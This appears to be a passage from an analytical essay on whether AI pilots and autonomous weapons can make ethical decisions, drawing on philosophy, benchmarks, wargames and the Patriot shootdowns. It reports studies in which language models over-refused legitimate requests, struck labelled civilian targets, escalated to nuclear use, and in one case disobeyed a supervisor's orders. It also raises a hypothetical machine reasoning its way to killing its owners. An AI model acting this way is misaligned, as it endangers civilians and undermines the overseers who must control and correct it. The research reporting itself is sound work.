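A machine that could understand duties might escape some of these objections, but *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) argues that nobody could safely use it as a weapon. Bellaby distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy. A machine acts autonomously if it works without supervision, even though people have set its goals and limits. It has autonomy only if it can also reflect on those goals and reject them.

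Bellaby thinks that a machine without autonomy only appears to make its own decisions. Learning may lead it to behave very differently from anything its programmers foresaw, but it is still carrying out their purposes, and moral responsibility for the killing stays with people who cannot control each choice. Arkin and Omand could accept most of this, because neither claims that the machine would be a moral agent. Bellaby's point raises a difficulty about who should answer for the machine's decision, but it does not show that the decision is wrong.

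A machine with autonomy could question everything people had told it, including whether its own side's lives mattered more than the enemy's. If it started from a general right to life, it might calculate that killing its owners would cause less harm overall. It might also decide that poverty or global warming was a greater threat than the war. Human soldiers can refuse orders too, and armies expect them to refuse unlawful ones. But Bellaby argues that people begin with attachments and a sense of their own worth, whereas a machine would have only the values programmed into it and could discard those.

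Bellaby sets a very demanding standard for autonomy, under which a machine must be able to revise its most basic assumptions, then whatever it used to revise them, and so on without end. No human pilot does that. People question some of their beliefs while relying on others, and armies still trust them with weapons. If a machine needed only as much autonomy as a pilot has, it might be less erratic than Bellaby expects, although an air force would need good evidence of that before arming it.

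A machine that could refuse to kill would have the ability Leveringhaus values in human soldiers, but Bellaby thinks a machine free to defy its owners would be useless as a weapon. Engineers could avoid part of this conflict by letting the software refuse an attack but never start one without an order. Arkin's governor already works this way, although it refuses only when a coded condition fails. Software with wider freedom to refuse still could not attack its owners, but it might hold fire when the people it was protecting needed it to shoot.

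## Whether training can supply the judgement that rules leave out

Even if nobody can write combat judgement down as rules, software might learn it from examples, as people largely do. To train a system on the case of the ejected airman, an air force could collect thousands of scenes of downed crews and ask experienced pilots and military lawyers to mark each one "attack" or "hold fire", without anyone having to define a hostile act. The software starts with random settings, produces an answer for each scene, and changes its settings slightly whenever the answer is wrong. After enough rounds, its answers match the experts' on most of the training scenes and, if all goes well, on new ones.

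But nobody can read the definition from the trained network afterwards either. Arkin's governor reports which rule blocked an attack, so a lawyer can check the rule. A trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and researchers can only partly interpret what they do. The network may have learned that men with raised hands are surrendering, or it may have learned to spare men standing on snow, because the training pictures of surrenders came from a winter war. Either way, it would classify those pictures correctly. A trained network, unlike an ordinary computer, can resemble Wittgenstein's pupil, who adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004. An air force would have to find such mistakes by testing, and it can test only the cases that somebody has thought of.

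Software learned to dogfight through trial and error in simulation, but this method is harder to apply to ethics. A simulator can determine who shot down whom, but somebody has to score whether sparing a crippled bomber was right. That again requires the numerical weights that Omand wants commanders to set.

Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and reason in words. They start with an advantage in moral judgement because their training text includes a great deal of human argument about right and wrong, along with military manuals and court judgments. Most public tests of machine moral judgement therefore use them. Language models do not usually fly aircraft, but one could direct the software that does. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a language model gave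 each defending robot a role, such as guarding a perimeter, capturing an intruder or destroying it, and separate control software worked out the movements. When the model assigned the role of destroying an intruder, the control software stopped enforcing the minimum distance that otherwise kept the robot away from its target.

### Advice that people prefer

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. A university student had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model but now obsolete, had written the other. Participants didn't know that a model had written any of the passages, and they rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness.

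In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues gave a later model, GPT-4o, a harder test by comparing its advice with that in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These results make it hard to argue that software can only apply crude rules, because no programmer wrote down the considerations the models raised. But the studies measured how good the advice seemed to members of the public, and a fluent answer can seem good without being right. The studies also used dilemmas from ordinary life, with the facts already set out.

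### Knowing the law and applying it

Language models know the law of armed conflict fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and official ethics. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 did best, averaging 95.4 per cent, and the small Mistral 7B did worst, with 81.1 per cent. Guessing among the three options would score about 33 per cent.

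One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can pick it without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a pilot would have to decide. Another question is about how an ethics official should respond to an enquiry about a senior officer's financial disclosure. The test therefore measures knowledge of the rules. Even strong models scored lower on categories that involve moral reasoning or the treatment of detainees.

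Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, asked models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios taken from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios included legal problems such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models used these to mark the answers by majority vote.

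| Model tested | Legal compliance | Refused to answer | Also a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% | No |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% | No |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% | No |

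The best model broke the law about once in every twelve opportunities. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. Models that named the relevant legal limits usually complied with them, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because a model had failed to identify a limit. This fits McDowell's view that good judgement depends largely on what a person notices. The finding also suggests a simple improvement, which is to have models reason explicitly before answering. When five of them did so, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

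The exact scores may be unreliable because the three judges, which took first, second and fourth place, marked their own answers as well as the others'. The paper also dates its tests to January and February 2026, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro until March. Bias among the judges could explain a gap of a few points between two leading models, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 92 and 31 per cent.

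That larger gap matters for aircraft, which cannot count on a link to a data centre and may have to carry a small model on board. Compressing the small models to save memory made them worse still. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent at the strongest compression.

The study compared the models with one another, not with officers, so it cannot show whether a trained person would do better or worse than 92 per cent. Companies have since released stronger models.

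Good judgement includes knowing when a rule should give way. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 versions of models from seven families by asking for help in getting round rules. Some of the rules were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed for justified exceptions. The models tended to refuse whether or not the rule was defensible. Developers train models to refuse many requests, so this may reflect a company's caution more than a limit on what software can learn. Still, training can evidently produce the rigidity it was supposed to correct. Unless the rule is an order to fire, a weapon is usually safer if it respects rules too much than too little.

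### Choosing targets over a long conflict

Drinkall (2025) ran the public test closest to an air campaign, described in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. In each of 90 simulations, one language model controlled six invented nations in a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, the model chose up to three actions for each nation from a list of 30. The list included diplomatic moves, strikes on military sites, and strikes on five plainly civilian targets, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city.

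Meta's Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its simulations, with an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation. GPT-4o did so in about a third, with an average of 1.50, and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 per cent, with an average of 0.90. These strikes were rare, since each simulation allowed up to 252 actions. But the list named the targets, including the hospital, so none of the strikes could be excused as misidentification.

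Because the targets were correctly labelled, coded prohibitions like those in Arkin's governor would have prevented all of these strikes. The result is therefore a good reason to place fixed prohibitions around a learned system, but not to reject learned systems altogether. The prohibitions would help less with the dual-use targets on the list, such as bridges and power stations, which may be lawful to attack depending on the circumstances. Each model struck these about 15 to 17 times per simulation, and the results don't show how many of those strikes were excessive.

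The models also accepted more harm as the conflicts went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty estimate based on past attacks. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates are rough, since each rests on three historical cases, but the average rose for all three models.

Researchers first warned of such behaviour in models that are now obsolete. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of nations in a simulated crisis, and all of them escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up by Xu and colleagues, who reported similar results from 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

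Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

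GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Both of its all-out nuclear strikes happened because the simulation replaced its choice with a more extreme one, as it sometimes did to represent an accident. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

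These games are limited evidence about combat pilots, because the models may have treated nuclear weapons as moves in a contest with a winner, and a pilot does not decide whether to start a nuclear war. Together with the rising casualty figures in the air conflict, though, the games suggest that a model can behave worse near the end of a long, losing struggle than when it answers a single question. A test of an AI pilot would therefore need to cover whole missions.

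### Different answers to the same question

All these results concern verdicts that are wrong, or that many people would consider wrong. A model can also fail by changing its verdict when nothing important has changed. An AI pilot that would fire on one wording of an order and hold fire on another with the same meaning has no settled judgement about the case.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured this. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country involved and adding sentences. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B), changing only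 the order of the possible answers.

In the scenarios about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 67 per cent, at least four of the five answers matched. For 24 per cent, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear threat or strike and sometimes did not. Part of this variation comes from a setting that makes a model's choice of words slightly random. Turning the setting down would have made the answers more consistent, but it would not have made the model better at identifying the right one.

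Some of the other changes in the study were relevant to the decision. Models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31 per cent of cases when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, but real states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible raised the rate for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points, and a human adviser might react to that information too. Language is a clearer example of an irrelevant change that affected recommendations. In a study by Touchent, which Jensen and colleagues cite, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

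Refusals can also be arbitrary, whereas a pilot's duties are the same whether or not a war is politically sensitive for a software company. In the law-of-war scenarios, Li and colleagues found that the three leading commercial models refused to answer those derived from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was just as severe.

Consistent answers can still be bad ones. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's games, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in most of the games it played. The figures are not directly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 would have seemed much less aggressive to anyone who had seen only its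 answers to the single questions.

Inconsistency in a model's answers might be useful, because an AI pilot could run the same case through its model several times and refer the case to a person whenever the answers differed. This would partly solve the problem of detecting unusual cases, but it would not catch a mistake that the model made every time. Nobody has measured how consistent human pilots would be on the same cases.

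### A right answer about the wrong scene

An AI pilot may also reason well from mistaken facts. If a camera system labels a rescue helicopter as a gunship, the pilot will kill the people on board even if its judgement about gunships is sound. The Kuwaiti forces apparently made this type of mistake about the three American jets.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test with written scenarios, replacing up to 80 per cent of the tactical details in each with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. When 40 per cent of the details were replaced, the quality score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Removing the same share lowered it only to 0.74. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the others, whereas a careful officer would have treated the contradiction as a reason to check. The score covers target choice, use of forces, timing and protection of one's own side,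 so it does not show how much more often the models broke the law when given conflicting reports.

Even a written scenario full of contradictions gives the model a lot of help, because a person has already put the world into words. Someone who writes "a man crouches at the edge of a wood with a radio" has already identified the man, his posture and the radio, and has judged that the radio matters enough to mention. An aircraft would instead get a few dozen warm pixels from an infrared camera or a blurred radar return.

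The two sources of error compound. If an AI pilot identifies the scene correctly in 80 per cent of cases and reaches the right verdict in 90 per cent of those, it will get 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of all cases right for the right reasons, plus a few by luck. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model's good score on a written test is only an upper limit on how well it could do in the air.

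Simulations with moving aircraft often leave identification out too. Acharya and colleagues gave their robots noiseless sensors and perfect detection within their field of view, and say they do not claim to represent the real world. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes a defence game in which language models direct a team against intruders. In its main version every contact is an intruder, so the models never have to judge whether one is harmless. A harder version adds birds and civilian drones that approach at similar speeds, and each model sees a picture of every contact before deciding. In another, the intruders are disguised as birds. These versions are much closer to the pilot's problem with the doubtful radar contact, although a mistake in the game loses the team a defender rather than killing passengers.

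No public test has examined the ethical choices of an AI pilot in flight. The flight tests left those choices to people, and the tests of moral judgement used language models that were not flying aircraft.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

DARPA's research programme Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) might eventually close part of this gap. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, it aims to develop numerical measures of how ethically difficult a proposed use of autonomy is and how ready a system is to cope with that difficulty. The programme does not build weapons or the software for them. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares these measures to technology readiness levels, the scale that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature a technology is.

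DARPA (2024) explained that contractors would build software that generates many versions of a military scenario, each more ethically difficult than the last. A test might begin with a missile launcher in an empty desert, then add a road, a bus on the road, and a report that the bus is carrying soldiers. A system that handled the desert and the road but attacked the bus would be ready for missions up to a certain difficulty. To produce such a scale, the contractors have to break ethical behaviour down into separate values and find a way to quantify each.

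Ranking the scenarios by difficulty will be hard because it means comparing unlike things. A case with one civilian and a doubtful identification may be harder or easier than one with twenty civilians and a certain identification, depending on what the attack would achieve. The same problem makes "excessive" so difficult to code, and the contractors would have to settle it before they could rank the scenarios. A machine could also score well without being ethical in any broader sense. DARPA defines military operational values as the principles that guide military personnel in operations, and gives particular weight to following the commander's intent. A system that faithfully carried out a commander's bad intentions might do well on that part of the test.

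DARPA awarded seven contracts, to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) says ASU academics are working with the Australian team. CoVar's contract is worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. Several of the contractors also make weapons or military software, so they are helping to design a measure that customers may later apply to their products.

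When DARPA announced the contracts in December 2024, the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." The work was to take 24 months, and DARPA promised to make it public. It appears not to have published a score for any system yet. The programme provides only for a virtual demonstration, so even a success would not show how an aircraft would perform with real sensors.

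### A developer's view of its own models

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, argued publicly over the reliability of language models for weapons. The department wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance of American citizens and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February, as The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026) reported.

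Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In its statement, it called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. But it said that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It also said that it had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

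The Pentagon had already begun designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. That designation would bar defence contractors from using Anthropic's software. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also made a second threat, which treated Claude as essential to national security. Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, TechRadar reported.

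Anthropic's assessment that its own product is unreliable is more believable than praise would be, because the company risked losing customers by giving it. But Anthropic also had an interest in refusing because, as TechRadar pointed out, the developer would probably be blamed if its model hallucinated while controlling a weapon. The tests of legal compliance and consistency broadly support the company's assessment, at least for models of that date. They are much weaker evidence about software such as Hivemind, which was built to fly aircraft rather than answer questions. Anthropic did not say what error rate would be low enough, so there is no agreed point at which a better model would count as reliable.

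## Whether fast computation can replace deliberation

Even if a model became reliable, the person supervising it might not have time to check its decisions. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* reported that the X-62A's AI agents flew nose to nose with a crewed F-16 at up to 1,200 miles an hour and came within 2,000 feet of it. Two aircraft closing at a combined 1,200 miles an hour cover ten miles in 30 seconds and 2,000 feet in little more than a second.

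A pilot usually needs longer than that to respond to something unexpected. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on avoiding mid-air collisions divides the response into steps. The last column below shows how much closer the two aircraft would get during each step.

| Step | Seconds | Distance closed at 1,200 mph |
|---|---|---|
| See the object | 0.1 | 176 ft |
| Recognise it as an aircraft | 1.0 | 1,760 ft |
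| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 | 8,800 ft |
| Decide which way to turn | 4.0 | 7,040 ft |
| Move the controls | 0.4 | 704 ft |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 | 3,520 ft |
| **Total** | **12.5** | **22,000 ft (4.2 miles)** |

These times are rough, and they describe a pilot avoiding another aircraft. A supervisor who only has to press a veto button saves the two seconds the aircraft takes to turn, but may need longer to judge whether a shot is justified than a pilot needs to see that two aircraft are about to collide.

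Distance can add further delay. If the supervisor is on another continent, the picture from the aircraft may travel up to a satellite 36,000 kilometres high and back down, and the command returns the same way. The round trip of about 144,000 kilometres takes almost half a second at the speed of light, and the equipment at each end adds more delay. A fighter pilot directing an uncrewed wingman by radio from a few miles away would hardly notice a delay unless the enemy jammed the link.

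Pilots have the least time in close fights, where each side generally knows who the other is. At the same closing speed, the doubtful radar contact sixty kilometres away would take almost two minutes to arrive. A missile it fired would arrive sooner, but the pilot would probably still have time to ask a controller about the contact. The claim that people are too slow is therefore more convincing for manoeuvring and self-defence than for identifying a distant aircraft.

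A Spanish fighter pilot noted in the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that software can turn an aircraft so hard that the person inside passes out, and that this may sometimes be the only way to gain an advantage. He asked whether the software should then fire by itself. He also asked whether a pilot should make every weapons decision when waiting for a human to react takes critical seconds, but he gave no measured reaction times.

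### What people do in a few seconds

People under this kind of pressure seldom weigh one option against another. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires. The commanders compared two or more options in fewer than 12 per cent of them. In more than 80 per cent, they recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually worked.

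Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. An experienced person notices a pattern of cues and immediately senses what to expect, what is achievable and what to do. If there is time, they imagine carrying out the action and look for problems. If they find any, they adjust the action or consider the next option that comes to mind. If events contradict their expectations, they reconsider what kind of situation they are in.

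One of Klein's cases is from February 1991, when Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw a radar contact heading from the Kuwaiti coast towards the fleet. On his screen it looked like one of the American A-6 attack aircraft that had been returning along a similar path. Riley felt almost at once that it was a missile, and his ship shot it down. It was an Iraqi Silkworm, but he could not explain how he had known. Klein later suggested that the missile had first appeared on radar further from the coast than an A-6 would have, because it flew lower.

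Software could imitate much of this, since trained networks are good at recognising patterns. But quick recognition, whether by pilots or software, is reliable only under certain conditions. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on the errors of intuition, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that people should trust quick judgements only if the environment has regular patterns and the person has had long practice with good feedback. A dogfight simulator meets both conditions. Telling an airliner from a bomber in wartime probably doesn't, because real cases are rare and enemies try to mislead.

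The best-known account of quick moral judgement is the dual-process theory of Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist. Most people would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene argues that pushing someone provokes a fast emotional aversion, while slower, controlled reasoning counts the lives saved. In a 2008 experiment, he and his colleagues gave people a distracting task while they considered such dilemmas. The task slowed judgements in favour of saving more lives, but not judgements against it.

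On this theory, a hurried pilot may lack both kinds of thinking, because a symbol on a screen provokes little aversion to harm and there is no time for the slower reasoning. Omand makes a similar division in his Engelsberg Ideas essay, saying that a sound decision must combine analysis with the emotional thinking through which people apply their values.

Critics dispute the link between speed and moral outlook. In *The Intuitive Greater Good?*, Bago and De Neys (2019) had people answer moral dilemmas twice, first under time pressure with a distracting task and then after reflection. Most of those whose final answer was to save more lives had given the same answer the first time. The philosopher Guy Kahane argues that an answer takes effort when it goes against a person's intuition, whichever moral theory it fits. The evidence therefore doesn't support the simple view that pilots supply the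 feeling and machines the reasoning.

### Deliberation before the flight

Much of a pilot's deliberation happens on the ground. Commanders write rules of engagement, crews discuss what they will do if a contact does not answer, and pilots practise until the response is a habit. If a pilot then carries out the plan in two seconds, the decision still reflects that earlier deliberation.

The designers of an AI pilot can make the same claim. They deliberate when they decide how the software should respond, argue about hard cases, and test it in far more simulated fights than any squadron could fly. But a pilot who attended the briefing knows why the plan calls for a shot at a certain range, and may notice that the reason no longer applies. Software that has learned only the response cannot detect this. Its designers may also have finished their work years before the war, whereas a crew can brief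 on the morning of the flight.

In Defence in Depth, David Whetham and Kenneth Payne, who ran the nuclear war games described earlier, discuss what is lost when fast computation replaces deliberation. In 1982 Admiral Sandy Woodward was leading the British fleet towards the Falkland Islands when an aircraft approached on an intercept course. The law and his rules of engagement allowed him to shoot it down, but he held fire. It was a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro. A year later Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American nuclear missiles was false.

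Whetham and Payne accept that machines might make better ethical decisions than people in most situations, but they worry about the exceptions. They do not see how engineers would build a system that kept evaluating whether to attack after the situation met every criterion for an attack.

These examples are one-sided, because people remember doubts that proved correct. On 4 May 1982 the destroyer HMS Glasgow warned Woodward's fleet that Argentine jets were attacking. After several false alarms, officers on the carrier HMS Invincible dismissed the warning. An Exocet missile then hit HMS Sheffield, and 20 of her crew died. A fair comparison would count mistaken doubts like this one alongside Woodward's and Petrov's.

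Whetham and Payne mention the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of machines designed to be uncertain about their instructions and to check what people want before acting. They add that such machines might just hesitate. An AI pilot would also have nobody to ask in the last three seconds before two aircraft meet.

AI systems that reason at length also take time. Suppose a language model writes 100 words of reasoning a second and needs 1,000 words to consider an attack. In those ten seconds, two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles an hour would cover more than three miles. The numbers are invented, but they show why one program may fly the aircraft while another weighs the reasons. The slower program could set limits for a fast controller, as a commander does for a pilot. But if the scene then changed, the controller would be acting on outdated reasons, and the slower program's good score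 on an ethics test would be weak evidence of how well the controller would act in those last seconds.

### Software that may overrule the pilot

Air forces already let the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system take the controls without the pilot's approval. The system pulls the jet away from the ground at about five times the force of gravity, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

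Engineers had tried warnings first. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that warnings produced false alarms and could not help a pilot who was unconscious or disoriented. The designers of the automatic system gave it three priorities, in this order:

1. Do not harm the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not interfere with the mission.
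3. Avoid hitting the ground.

Avoiding the ground comes last among the collision avoidance system's priorities. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that the software does nothing if it cannot verify its data on the aircraft's attitude, because a wrong manoeuvre could cause a crash. Pilots also tend to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected.

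To find out how long the software should wait before taking over, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped engineers judge whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The time between that limit and the last moment the jet could still clear the ground is called the nuisance budget. The software acts within this interval, so it takes over only when an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

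The automatic ground collision avoidance system has a good record. Testing covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, but its figures are close to an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

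This success does not show that software should also decide when to fire. Almost every pilot wants to avoid the ground, so the software can safely act on that assumption. It also doesn't have to recognize disguise or surrender, as software that fires on people would. It can safely wait until the last moment to act, whereas a pilot who waits that long to fire may be killed. If it takes over by mistake, the pilot regains control within a few seconds, but a mistaken missile strike on an airliner cannot be undone. The pilot can also override the system, as Defence Blog notes, whereas the people in an enemy aircraft cannot override a decision to fire on them.

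Missile evasion falls between the two. In the Have Remy project, the X-62A's software dodged simulated missiles. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compared the project to the ground-collision system. An enemy could fake a missile warning to make such software break off an attack, but a needless turn would rarely kill anyone.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

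The Patriot, an American ground-based air defence system, provides evidence about human supervision of software that can kill. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes what went wrong with the system during the invasion of Iraq. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on it for more than 35 years.

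On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence. The Register (2004) reported that the British defence minister blamed a system error linked to a failure of the aircraft's identification equipment. He also said the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology, and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

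Commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check a target again before firing. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher fires as soon as it is ready. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

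An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The step that was meant to add judgement failed because the officer did not know, or had forgotten, how the software would interpret his order.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, reported that the two shootdowns killed three aircrew. It also listed an incident in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it, so having a pilot make the decision did not prevent this kind of error either. The board still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage.

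The batteries fired on eleven occasions during those weeks, nine times at real missiles and twice at friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the two shootdowns amount to only one for every 20,500 sorties. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even software that is almost always right can be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires.

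The physicist Theodore Postol said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, since the Iraqi air force was grounded. A rule against firing at aeroplanes would not have saved either crew, because the software had classified both targets as missiles.

The crews also had reasons to fire when in doubt. Slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that failing to launch could cost thousands of lives, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill 10, firing minimises expected deaths whenever the chance *p* of a real missile satisfies

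1,000 × *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*)

which means whenever *p* is above about 1 per cent. If the missile would kill only 10 people, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. A supervisor's doubts therefore matter much less when the crew expects a chemical warhead than when it expects an ordinary one.

### Why supervisors miss mistakes

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of them. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the other instruments, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

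Related experiments found the same kinds of error in airline pilots as in students. The same researchers later found that participants made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

Hawley adds that supervisors spend most of their time watching nothing happen. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators lose track of the situation and are slow to intervene when something goes wrong. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army has since trained crews to question the software, but he says similar mistakes still occur in tests when events do not go as planned.

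A supervisor can therefore add judgement, but only if they have enough time and training, and information that does not come from the software they supervise. Someone who sees only a symbol marked "hostile" has little basis for vetoing an attack. A fighter pilot who directs several uncrewed wingmen while flying and fighting may be in that position.

### Speed as a choice

The Patriot's history also shows that commanders have some control over how quickly they must act. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles, where a person would have been too slow and a mistaken shot mattered less. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and Hawley says the apparent success made the Army complacent. He warned about the danger in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns.

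After the Patriot friendly fire incidents, an Army briefing recommended manual operation and safe areas for friendly aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control. These measures don't require anyone to think faster. A safe area, for instance, lets a crew rule out the aircraft inside it as targets before they appear.

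Omand treats the loss of time to deliberate as a result of modern weapons, and an enemy can certainly cause it by firing many missiles at once. Hawley accepts that people cannot approve each shot during such an attack. But a commander could let an aircraft's software dodge missiles on its own and still require a person to approve long-range shots, when there may be a minute or more to decide. Whetham and Payne doubt that such limits would last, because "defensive weapon" has no firm definition and no military wants to fall behind.

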